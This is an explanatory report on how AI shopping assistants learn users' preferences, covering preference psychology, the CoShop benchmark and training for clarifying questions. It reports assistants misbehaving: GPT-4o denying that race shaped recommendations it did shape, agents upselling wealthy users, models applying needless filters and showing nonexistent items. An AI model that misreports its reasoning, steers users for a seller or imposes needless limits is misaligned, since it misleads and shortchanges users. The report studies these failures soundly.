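A clarifying question only works if the user can answer it. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a budget but may have no preference about lug depth (the height of the rubber studs on the sole) because they have never heard of it. An assistant can help them form one by showing examples or explaining what the feature does. In a 2026 shopping test, five language models seldom did this well, and their simulated shoppers usually ended up with a product other than the target.

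### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think that people often build their preferences while choosing, instead of retrieving ones they already hold. In 1995, Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the main evidence for this view, known as preference reversals. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared two bets with chips worth 25 cents each:

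- The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth the same on average:

Safe bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

The gamblers chose the safe bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did so. If people were reporting a stored preference, they should have ranked the bets the same way in both tasks.

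Slovic attributes much of the effect to the form of the answer, because naming a price draws attention to the sums of money at stake. When researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with cinema passes, restaurant dinners and the like, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Several economists tried to eliminate the effect by raising the stakes or explaining the bets more clearly, but mostly failed. It disappeared in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that don't apply to someone buying one pair of boots.

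In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that consumers can process only so much information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them in ways that depend on the task. Fischhoff had raised a similar doubt in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991).

If these psychologists are right, users have not yet formed some of the preferences they leave unstated. A wheelchair user needs step-free access however the assistant phrases the question. But the same traveller may not know how much a quieter room is worth to them until they compare two rooms, and their answer may change depending on whether they are choosing between the rooms or naming a price. Slovic and two colleagues compared people who elicit such values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

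### Preferences that exist but are hard to report

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepts that preference construction often matters, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging features on an absolute scale. Someone who doesn't know how firm "medium" is can't say whether they would like a medium pillow, but they might pick the same pillow every time they tried several. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on the paper, Simonson also thinks that researchers have exaggerated the role of construction by using methods likely to produce it, and that people have "dormant" preferences that deserve more study.

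A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), points out that constructed preferences can be stable. A person who constructs a preference the same way each time will look perfectly consistent. The reply also objects that Simonson never makes clear what an "inherent" preference is.

The dispute affects what an assistant should try to do. If preferences are dormant, there is a right answer, and a better assistant will find it more often. If people construct their preferences, two good assistants could lead the same person to different boots without either being wrong.

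Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) provide evidence in *Generating Objectives* that people overlook many of their own aims, even for an important decision. They asked business students to list everything relevant to choosing a business school, then showed them a checklist of 28 objectives. The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, but had thought of only 6.0 of those themselves. Of these students, 71% had left at least one of their five most important objectives off their own list, and 10% had left off the most important one.

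These students had already chosen a school, so they had probably considered some of the missing objectives before, which fits Simonson's view. But the checklist may also have persuaded some students that an objective they had never cared about was important.

An assistant can prompt users without giving them a list to tick. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important ones were missing. Sample objectives helped less. If a user is buying boots, an assistant might say that first-time buyers often forget something important, and ask about comfort, safety and upkeep.

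### Ask, show or explain

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, proposed a model of how an assistant helps users form preferences, which they call CoPref. It sorts the features of a product into three kinds:

| Kind of feature | Example in hiking boots | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Fit | An example |
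| Credence | Lug depth | An explanation |

The terms come from economics, where they describe how buyers judge quality. In 1970, Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before a purchase from those they discover through use. In 1973, Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't easily judge even after use. CoPref instead uses the terms to describe how people learn what they want. For example, a shopper can't tell whether a jumper's dye is toxic by wearing it, but they don't need an explanation to know they would rather it wasn't.

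In CoPref, a user starts with preferences about only a few features. If *Sₜ* is the set of features on which the user has a preference at turn *t*, and *U(mₜ)* is the set that the assistant's message *mₜ* unlocks, then

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ U(mₜ)

An assistant can learn a user's price requirement by asking about it, but the user can't answer a question about lug depth until the assistant has explained what lugs do.

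Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as neckline, material and price. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. No feature except gender fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

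The researchers recruited mostly young participants by word of mouth, and they had no comparison group that simply answered the same question twice. The casino gamblers also named prices easily, so these answers show that people could respond after seeing examples, but not that their preferences would still hold when the sweater arrived.

### The shopper and the assistant as a team

CoShop is a test built on this model. It has 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues: clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each shopper represents a real customer, and the target is the last item the customer bought, read or rated highly. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, plays the shopper and sees only the preferences the shopper has formed so far.

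The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue alone and writes a report recommending five items, from which the shopper picks one. Team accuracy is the share of shoppers who pick the target. The assistant has to put the target on the shortlist, and the shopper has to recognise it:

Team accuracy = P(target on shortlist) × P(shopper picks it, if it is there)

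For GPT-5.2 with clothes, this is 0.65 × 0.86, or 56%, the highest score of any model in any catalogue.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% across the three catalogues when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. Unformed preferences explain only part of this drop. In an intermediate version where shoppers could answer a question about any feature, Sonnet averaged about 51%. So roughly 43 of the 67 lost points came from having to gather the preferences at all, and the other 24 from preferences that Sonnet couldn't learn just by asking.

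The clothing results are the easiest to compare because some models failed on long film and book requests for technical reasons, such as running out of room for text. The last column covers the same conversations as the column before it.

| Model, clothes only | Every preference stated | All could be learned by asking | Some needed examples or explanations | Target on shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
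| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 45% | 26% | 32% |

Books were much harder. GPT-4.1 mini led with 20%, and GPT-5.2 managed only 6%.

### Why shoppers pass over the right item

Thirty-five of every 100 clothes shoppers GPT-5.2 served never saw the target item on the shortlist, and another 9 saw it but chose something else. A shopper who doesn't know that boots can run narrow or wide may see five similar brown pairs and pick one by its colour.

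To find out why shoppers passed over the target, Saracay and colleagues replayed the final choice with complete descriptions of all five items. This helped GPT-OSS-120B's shoppers considerably, because its reports had left out or misstated many features, but it made little difference for most of the others. When the shoppers also received their full set of preferences, most of the remaining gap closed, and they chose the target more often than the assistants had made it their top recommendation.

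No model uncovered more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences in any catalogue. An assistant can search only for the preferences it has learned, so the ones it missed also help explain why so many targets never reached the shortlist.

### How the assistants used their turns

The assistants asked many questions, but often unhelpful ones. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said, and the model ended 37% of its conversations after only two turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed shoppers items that weren't in the catalogue in 47% of conversations. When shoppers asked for more detail about a promising item, assistants often repeated features already discussed. GPT-4.1 mini did this in 35% of conversations.

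No model explained technical features without being asked, even though the instructions described the three kinds of feature and recommended brief explanations where users lacked knowledge. But the instructions also called for short messages, while the scoring counted only explanations at least a paragraph long. One sentence on lug depth could be enough for a real hiker but would earn no credit.

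The models did explain things when shoppers asked. In one published example, a shopper wants a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy". GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ask about fabric and, when the shopper asks what the differences are, give explanations that lead the shopper to choose cotton. Sonnet then ends the conversation without showing any dresses or finding the target. GPT-5.2 uses all 20 questions before it searches the catalogue, but then shows six dresses with detailed descriptions. The shopper realises from these that they want a collar, a gathered waist and no stretch, and GPT-5.2 finds the target on its next attempt.

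When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with ones listing every catalogue feature, the share of preferences the model uncovered rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Part of this gain comes from the simulation's rules, under which just mentioning an experience feature in a description can unlock it. A real person shown dozens of features for each dress would probably skip most of them.

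GPT-4.1 mini's average team accuracy was lower with access to the customer's purchase history (24%) than without it (36%). Past purchases may provide little information about features a shopper has never considered. The assistant also uncovered fewer preferences in conversation when it had the history.

### What CoShop assumes about shoppers

CoShop treats a past purchase as exactly what the customer wanted, though they may have bought it as a gift or because a nicer one had sold out. CoShop also turns nearly every recorded feature of the item into a preference, about 37 for a garment and 88 for a film. A viewer who liked a film without time travel therefore counts as wanting no time travel.

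The strict target makes some reasonable recommendations look like failures. Saracay and colleagues also calculated a score that gives credit for similar items. On this measure, the clothes that GPT-5.2's shoppers chose averaged about 92 out of 100, compared with 68 for random picks from a basic search. Many shoppers who missed the target probably chose something close to it.

A more serious problem is how the researchers decided which features a shopper understands. For each feature of the target, they compared how common its value is in the catalogue with how common it is among the customer's earlier purchases:

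s = log₂ (share of catalogue / share of purchases)

If black makes up 10% of the catalogue but 30% of a customer's purchases, *s* is about −1.6. Scores below −1 indicate a search feature, so this shopper can say they want black. Scores between −1 and 1 indicate an experience feature, and scores above 1 indicate a credence feature. Feature values the customer has never bought also count as credence features.

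This measures how unusual the purchase was for that customer, which is a poor indicator of what they know. Martial arts is an experience feature for all 100 film viewers, so none of them can say whether they want a martial arts film until the assistant describes one. An author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers. Price is an experience feature for the dress shopper, so they tell GPT-5.2 that they have no budget in mind, then reject a dress for exceeding their $40 budget.

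Scores also fall when GPT-OSS-120B misreads the assistants' questions. It identifies which features a question refers to, and it was right on 74% of the 50 questions checked. It often found no relevant feature where a person would have found one, and the shopper then gave a vague answer. For example, when GPT-5.2 asked about necklines, the dress shopper should have mentioned a collar but said that any neckline would do.

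Saracay and colleagues tried removing this step by making assistants label the feature behind each question, example and explanation. GPT-4.1 mini's team accuracy fell from 36% to 6% because the model got the catalogue's names for the features wrong. This mostly shows that the labels caused a new problem, though the researchers take it as a sign that misread questions were not the main cause of failure.

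Other assumptions make the shoppers easier to help than real people. A shopper forms a preference after a single example or explanation, and never forgets it or changes their mind. Yet *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon et al., 2008) reports that people often change their preferences while making a decision. A hiker might ask for deep lugs after hearing about mud, then drop the idea after learning how much the boots weigh. Because some assumptions raise the scores and others lower them, CoShop gives better evidence about which kinds of help work than about how often real shoppers would be disappointed.

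### Does helping also steer?

In CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences", the target fixes every preference before the conversation starts, and the assistant only affects which ones the shopper becomes aware of. Despite CoPref's name, these are much closer to Simonson's dormant preferences than to constructed preferences in Slovic's sense. An assistant that tried to talk the dress shopper into polyester would fail, so the test can't detect whether an assistant steers people.

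When an assistant explains lug depth to real users, it risks steering their attention to lugs instead of, say, weight. Shoppers tend to care more about a feature when a recommendation tool includes it, and the effect may persist in later choices made without the tool. West and co-authors argued in the early years of online shopping that people's choices depend partly on the setting, and that an electronic setting is very easy to redesign. A shop could have its assistant explain the advantages of whichever fabric earns the shop the most, without saying anything false.

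The dress conversation shows how hard it would be to tell help from persuasion. The shopper asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend a fabric, it suggested cotton or a stretch fabric for everyday wear, and the shopper then asked for cotton. In the simulation, cotton was the right answer from the start, but a real shopper giving the same reply might have been following advice. Some of the people in the sweater study who stated a preference after an explanation may also have been following advice.

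Doctors face the same difficulty with informed consent, and Slovic describes the philosopher MacLean's work on it. The doctor is supposed to provide information and leave the decision to the patient, but if the patient's preferences form during the consultation, the doctor is helping to create them. MacLean concluded that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. This takes a longer and more involved conversation, and MacLean offered no simple rules for it.

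Researchers could measure steering by having assistants explain the same features to similar users in different orders. If users bought boots with deeper lugs when the assistant explained lugs first than when it explained weight first, the order would have influenced their choice. That alone wouldn't show harm, since a shop's display also influences first-time buyers. A follow-up after a few months of walking would show whether either group regretted its boots.

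An assistant can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about the user's plans instead of the feature. Most people know whether they will be walking on muddy hillsides or gravel paths, even if they have no opinion on lugs, and the terrain largely determines how much grip they need. Taylor's librarians relied on this kind of question about purpose. Such questions work less well for matters of taste. The dress shopper who wanted nothing too fussy ended up with a frilled collar and puff sleeves, and an assistant could not have predicted that by asking where they planned to wear the dress.

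## Why do assistants often answer without asking, and can training change it?

A common explanation is that developers train assistants on people's ratings of single replies, and raters who can't see what a question leads to seldom rate it as highly as a full answer. Researchers have measured parts of this explanation and assumed the rest. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups rewarded small models based on the later results of their questions, and the models learned to ask more useful ones. Three groups also tested their models with real people, but on writing and image tasks, not recommendations.

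### How ratings could discourage questions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several replies to the same message. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly.

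In 2024, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, gave an early account of how this could discourage questions:

1. Raters see a request and some possible replies, but not the conversation that each reply would lead to.
2. A reply that attempts the task looks more helpful than a question. The raters did not write the request, so they often can't tell when the attempt rests on a wrong guess.
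3. Raters tend to favour long answers that cover many cases, while users have to read through them to find the part that applies.
4. Training pushes the assistant towards whatever raters prefer, so it learns to answer at once or to hedge at length.

In mathematical terms, the training maximises the first of these quantities, while the user cares about the second:

Single reply: E[U(θ, q, a)]

Whole conversation: E[U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …)]

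Here *U* is the value to the user, θ is what the user really wants, *q* is the request, each *a* is a reply from the assistant, and each *o* is a reply from the user. In the office cake example, the benefit of asking comes entirely from the cake the assistant recommends afterwards. A rater who sees only the question can't judge that recommendation, and a rater who sees the walnut cake can't tell whether it suits the guests.

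### Which steps have evidence behind them

The first step is well documented for at least one public collection of ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators and included conversations with several turns, but the annotators gave preferences only about the assistant's last reply. AI companies may collect their own ratings differently.

There is much less evidence that raters prefer a full answer to a useful question. Herlihy and colleagues call their account a conjecture, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, "speculate" that assistants answer without asking because raters judge single replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example, in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied a program that also deleted common words,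 which the user hadn't requested, and another asked about the user's needs. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the program, although it failed the task. This is a single case with an AI judge, so it is weak evidence about human raters.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They had GPT-3.5 write each message in place of the supporter, teacher or fundraiser. They then counted the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements that people use to check that they understand each other. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. It asked 84.8% fewer clarifying questions than people did in the lessons and none in the other two settings, where people also rarely asked them.

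Shaikh and colleagues conclude that training on preferences makes models ask fewer questions, while training them to imitate example replies doesn't make them ask more. In emotional support conversations, follow-up questions made up 20.0% of messages from a Mistral model trained only on examples and 16.0% from one also trained on preferences. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and both models asked clarifying questions in fewer than 1% of messages, so this comparison is weak evidence.

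Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to label 600 requests from a public collection of conversations, and more than 23% were labelled as missing a critical fact. One of these asked for places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly. In a separate test with invented film requests, the recommendations met more of the user's requirements when the assistant asked a few questions first. The simulated user always answered, and the researchers changed the assistant's prompts without retraining it.

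Other causes could also explain these findings, such as failing to notice that a detail is missing, as agents sometimes did on iPrefBench. *CollabLLM* separates the causes better because it trained the same model with different rewards. On a document-editing task, rewards that accounted for later turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement than rewards for the immediate reply. This is good evidence that rewarding only the immediate reply can make an assistant worse at conversation. But those rewards came from an AI judge and automatic measures, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm human ratings do.

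### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

The remedies from 2024 changed what the model earned a reward for. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, a user answers the assistant's question, sees its next reply, and only then judges whether the exchange was useful. The researchers used factual questions and treated each acceptable answer as the one a different user wanted. If *yᵢ* is the answer that user *i* wants and *ŷᵢ* is the one they receive, the score is the share of the *k* users who get the right answer:

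Score = (1/k) Σ [ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Suppose four people ask the same question about football, two meaning soccer and two meaning American football. A direct answer can satisfy only two of them, so it scores 0.5, while asking which sport they mean can score 1. If all four mean soccer, a direct answer can also score 1. The method then favours the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

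Three small open models were trained to ask a question every time. They scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher on F1, a measure of answer accuracy, than versions whose questions were ranked by a model of single-reply preferences. Language models simulated all the users. The experiment compares better questions with worse ones, so it doesn't test whether ordinary ratings favour answers over questions.

Learning when to ask was harder. When the trained version of Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from random choices. Always asking also raised its F1 score on questions with only one right answer, from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated users knew the right answer and may have hinted at it, even though the researchers discarded replies that contained it.

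Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, applied a similar idea to everyday requests, including one for a good book. GPT-4 invented a set of people and wrote an ideal answer to each request for each person. Mistral 7B, a small open model, then questioned a larger model that played the person. From ten conversations about each request, the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the small model on it:

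Reward = log P(ideal answer | request, conversation)

After two rounds of training, the new model gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. But the ideal answers used to reward its questions may be a poor guide to which questions matter. One invented person, Zara, is an astrophysicist who sails and receives anonymous letters. Her ideal advice about a job interview mentions the sailing and the letters, so a question that uncovered them could earn a reward even if it hardly changed the advice.

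### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues looked further ahead. For each possible reply, their system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages the results:

Reward = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

GPT-4o mini simulates a user who wants a particular document, program or solution to a maths problem, and another language model rates engagement. A question can therefore receive a high reward if it leads to a correct program two turns later.

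The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in this way. Its best version solved 16.5% of the maths problems, while the original model solved 12.5% when given a prompt that encouraged questions. Across the three kinds of task, the average relative improvement was 18.5%, but from low starting points. The engagement score rose much more, as expected, because the training rewarded engagement directly.

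### When the user can't answer yet

This kind of training can backfire when the user has not formed a preference. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose wishes become more specific during the conversation. The user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, then realise it should be a pet, and then settle on a cat. Asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help before the user has thought of a cat, but suggesting a cat or showing a draft about one does. A draft about a similar animal can also help by narrowing the possibilities.

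The reward for each reply is the number of wishes it helps the user discover, minus a penalty of up to 1 for being too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out the wishes from existing stories, articles and drawings, and Gemini 3 Flash played the user. On creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% for discovery, while the original model with a helpful prompt scored 39.0%. The trained versions of Llama improved on creative writing and drawing but not on technical writing.

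Wu's trained model scored 37.3% on creative writing, slightly below the original Llama model's 38.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the trained model often asking questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Their simulated user, like CoShop's shoppers, has wishes that are fixed from the start.

### Rewarding recovered details

The October 2026 work by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measures exactly how much missing information an assistant recovers. It uses requests for images, which the researchers prepared from detailed descriptions of photographs:

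1. A language model breaks each description into at least 20 details and writes a yes-or-no check for each.
2. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a model rewrites the rest as a short request.
3. The assistant questions a simulated user, which can see the full description but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a new description, and a judge checks it for each hidden detail.

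One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, with two birds nearby. Its eight hidden details include the horse and buggy pictured on the sign and the blue sky behind it. The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovers, so recovering six gives a reward of 0.75.

During training, Qwen3-8B attempts each request 32 times, and the method reinforces attempts that score above the average for that request. If the model would guess a detail correctly without asking, most attempts get credit for it, so asking about it gives little advantage. The training therefore mainly rewards questions about details the model would otherwise miss.

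The researchers trained one version with patient users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop early. If the assistant may ask up to *B* questions, the chance that an impatient user answers no more than *b* of them is

P(patience ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

If the assistant could ask up to ten questions, about 35% of these users would answer five or fewer. The assistant doesn't know when a user will stop.

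The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests. The approximate figures for the original model come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Questions allowed | Simulated user | Original model | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One per hidden detail | Patient | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
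| One per hidden detail | Impatient | About 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| The assistant decides when to stop | Impatient | About 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

Training barely changed how well the models could guess unstated requirements without asking, so most of the gain came from better questions. The original model rarely asked anything when it had the choice, and it recovered about as few requirements as when it couldn't ask at all.

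The trained models still tended to stop asking questions too early. With patient users, the version trained on impatient ones asked an average of 4.8 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Both versions had trained with a fixed number of questions, so they had never practised deciding when to stop. Training with impatient users also gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient.

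A model could score well by getting the simulated user to reveal too much. Pranav M R and colleagues checked 667 answers given to the version trained with patient users and found that the simulated user volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in them. But 31% of the answers contained at least two hidden details, although the simulated user was told to give one at a time. Most of these answers came from questions that named a topic but not the exact property, such as asking what is on the sign. Broad questions like this can be useful with real people too.

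### Results with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the version trained with patient users in a preregistered study of 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone completed three rounds with the trained model and three with the original.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
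|---|---|---|
| Gain in image similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The gain in similarity nearly doubled, but the scale doesn't show whether people would notice the difference. Participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner, though they read and wrote more words. Both models asked a question every turn until the participant stopped, so the study tested their choice of questions but not their ability to decide when to ask.

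In *CollabLLM*, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information.

The *DiscoverLLM* study had three groups of 25 participants. The share who rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10 was 84% with the trained model, 80% with the original model, and 72% with the original model given a helpful prompt. The difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants in both writing studies also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the results don't measure how many would have given up if they were free to leave.

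### Asking too much, and learning the simulator's habits

Training a model to ask questions can make it ask too many. Andukuri and colleagues found that when they trained their model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. They prevented this by also training it on the answers it gave at the end of its conversations. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem in a version of Qwen trained only to imitate successful conversations. In 43% of three-turn stretches, it offered options or asked questions in every turn instead of developing one idea.

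Even successful training can add many unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, Wu's trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones and 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 16.3% and 9.6% for the original model. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had learned something about when to ask. But if one request in ten were ambiguous, the trained model would ask 53 useful questions and 249 unnecessary ones in every 1,000 requests, compared with 16 and 86 for the original.

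Models may also adapt to the simulated user they train with. The 72% preference rate for *STaR-GATE* fell to 65% and 62% when other language models played the user, though weaker role-playing may explain part of the drop. *DiscoverLLM* kept its lead when the researchers changed the model playing the user or the rules it followed, but all the simulated users were still based on the same basic account of how people discover what they want.

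The image study found that people answered fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones, whereas its simulated users ran out of patience at random, however useful the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. A simulated user that behaved this way could help teach a model when to stop asking questions.

### Do the gains carry over to recommendations?

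None of these training studies tested real people choosing a hotel, a product or a film. Herlihy's study of film requests is the closest in subject, but it used simulated users and prompts. *STaR-GATE* included requests for recommendations among many other tasks and did not test people. Kim and colleagues tried their method on 50 unfamiliar tasks, ten of them travel plans. The trained model did better on the whole set, but they reported no separate result for travel. Pranav M R and colleagues mention another project, UserRL, which trained assistants on tasks including travel planning, but its study with people had only five participants.

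The image task also differs from a recommendation in ways that could matter. Participants could answer almost any question by looking at the photograph, but a first-time hiker has nothing similar to consult about the boots they want. The reward also gives partial credit for each recovered detail. An assistant that recovered seven of a traveller's eight unstated requirements would score 88%, even if the eighth was step-free access and the hotel could be useless without it. For recommendations, developers could instead reward the model only when its final choice meets every unstated requirement, and subtract a small penalty for each question.

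## When does an assistant assume too much?

An assistant that looks for hidden constraints can also imagine constraints the user doesn't have and act on them. It may reject a good option out of needless caution, or guess someone's preferences from the group they seem to belong to. It may reveal private information while trying to help, or replace a stated wish with what it thinks the user really wants. Researchers have found all four errors in models from 2025 and 2026. The last is the most disputed, because people do sometimes ask for things that don't serve their interests.

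### Needless caution

Suppose a user once booked a step-free hotel for a trip with their father, who uses a wheelchair. The assistant saved "needs step-free access" and now applies it when the user travels alone to a conference. If 20 of the 40 hotels nearby have step-free access, the filter removes the other 20 for no reason. The user will probably still get a usable hotel, but there is an even chance that the filter removed the one they would have liked best. A second needless filter that also removes half the hotels would raise that chance to about three in four.

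Assuming a requirement the user doesn't have usually does less harm than missing a real one, which can ruin a trip, but it is harder to notice because the user never sees the better hotel that the assistant left out.

Li and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on CORE-100 made this error even without a memory. Stored facts add another source of error. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with long-term memory, found that memory systems retrieved facts about the user even when the facts were irrelevant to the question, and that models then gave those facts too much weight.

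In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) had the model reason about whether a stored preference was relevant to the request before using it. This corrected 80% of the bad cases they observed in a large commercial assistant. Because those cases were all known to be bad, the figure doesn't show how often the method would ignore a memory that matters. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes dividing the memory by subject, so that the model uses only the relevant part. That would keep a user's diet out of career advice, but it wouldn't help with the father's wheelchair, because both trips belong under travel.

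### Guessing from group membership

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether hints about a user's race change what chatbots recommend. They sent seven models about 120,000 requests for US universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no hint of the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned something associated with a racial group, or used the grammar of a dialect.

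The researchers then looked up official statistics for each place *r* in the set of recommendations *R*, and averaged the share of people there who were of the user's race:

Mean share = (1/|R|) Σ (people of the user's race at *r* / all people at *r*)

This share rose considerably when users stated their race, except for White users. References associated with a race raised it less, but consistently, and dialect had a small effect that was only sometimes distinguishable from chance. Recommendations for White users hardly changed because they resembled what the models suggested to users who revealed nothing.

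In one example, a student asks which universities to consider and mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The model assumes the student is Black and bases its recommendations on that. Some students would welcome those suggestions, but this one hasn't mentioned their race, and anyone can volunteer. Such references are not clear-cut evidence that a model assumes too much, though, because volunteering also reflects the student's interests, and part of the change in recommendations could be a reasonable response to those.

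Kantharuban and colleagues also asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. When GPT-4o denied this to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no hint of race. The researchers found gaps of this kind in all seven models.

Those models are now old, but the pattern has appeared in later ones. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five small open models to recommend films after conversations that contained cultural references, slang or hobbies. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users changed none.

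The size of such effects depends on the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same identity change a model's behaviour in different ways, so a result for names may not hold for dialect.

Models can also guess the wrong group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of those people were White, so answering "White" every time would have been equally accurate. Claude recognised 96% of the White people and did about as well as chance for everyone else.

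Even a correct guess about a group is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose 30% of a group want to live near a particular kind of church, compared with 15% of other people. Members are twice as likely to want this, but an assistant that assumes they all do is wrong about 70% of them. It might reasonably add one neighbourhood near such a church to a shortlist, but it has no good reason to remove the others.

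### Guessing what a user can afford

The best evidence on recent leading models concerns wealth. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on identical requests from 32 invented users, whose profiles or emails the agents could access. For each request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", each agent recommended five options from a list of 200 with fixed prices.

Across flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes, eight of the 13 agents recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall. The flights it recommended averaged $198 more for wealthy users, and the insurance plans averaged $284 more a month.

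As Priyanshu and colleagues accept, a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat, so a price gap between recommendations to wealthy and poorer users doesn't prove harm by itself. But the agents' recommendations rose in price for wealthy users more than they fell for poorer users. Compared with recommendations made without personal data, recommended flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer users. Recommended insurance cost $172 more and $14 less, respectively. Much of the apparent personalisation consisted of selling more expensive products to people who could afford them.

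### Giving away private facts

An assistant can be right about a requirement and still do harm by acting on it. Suppose a company's travel coordinator asks about hotel arrangements, and the assistant replies that the user needs a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator can probably infer that the user has diabetes, even though the reply doesn't mention it.

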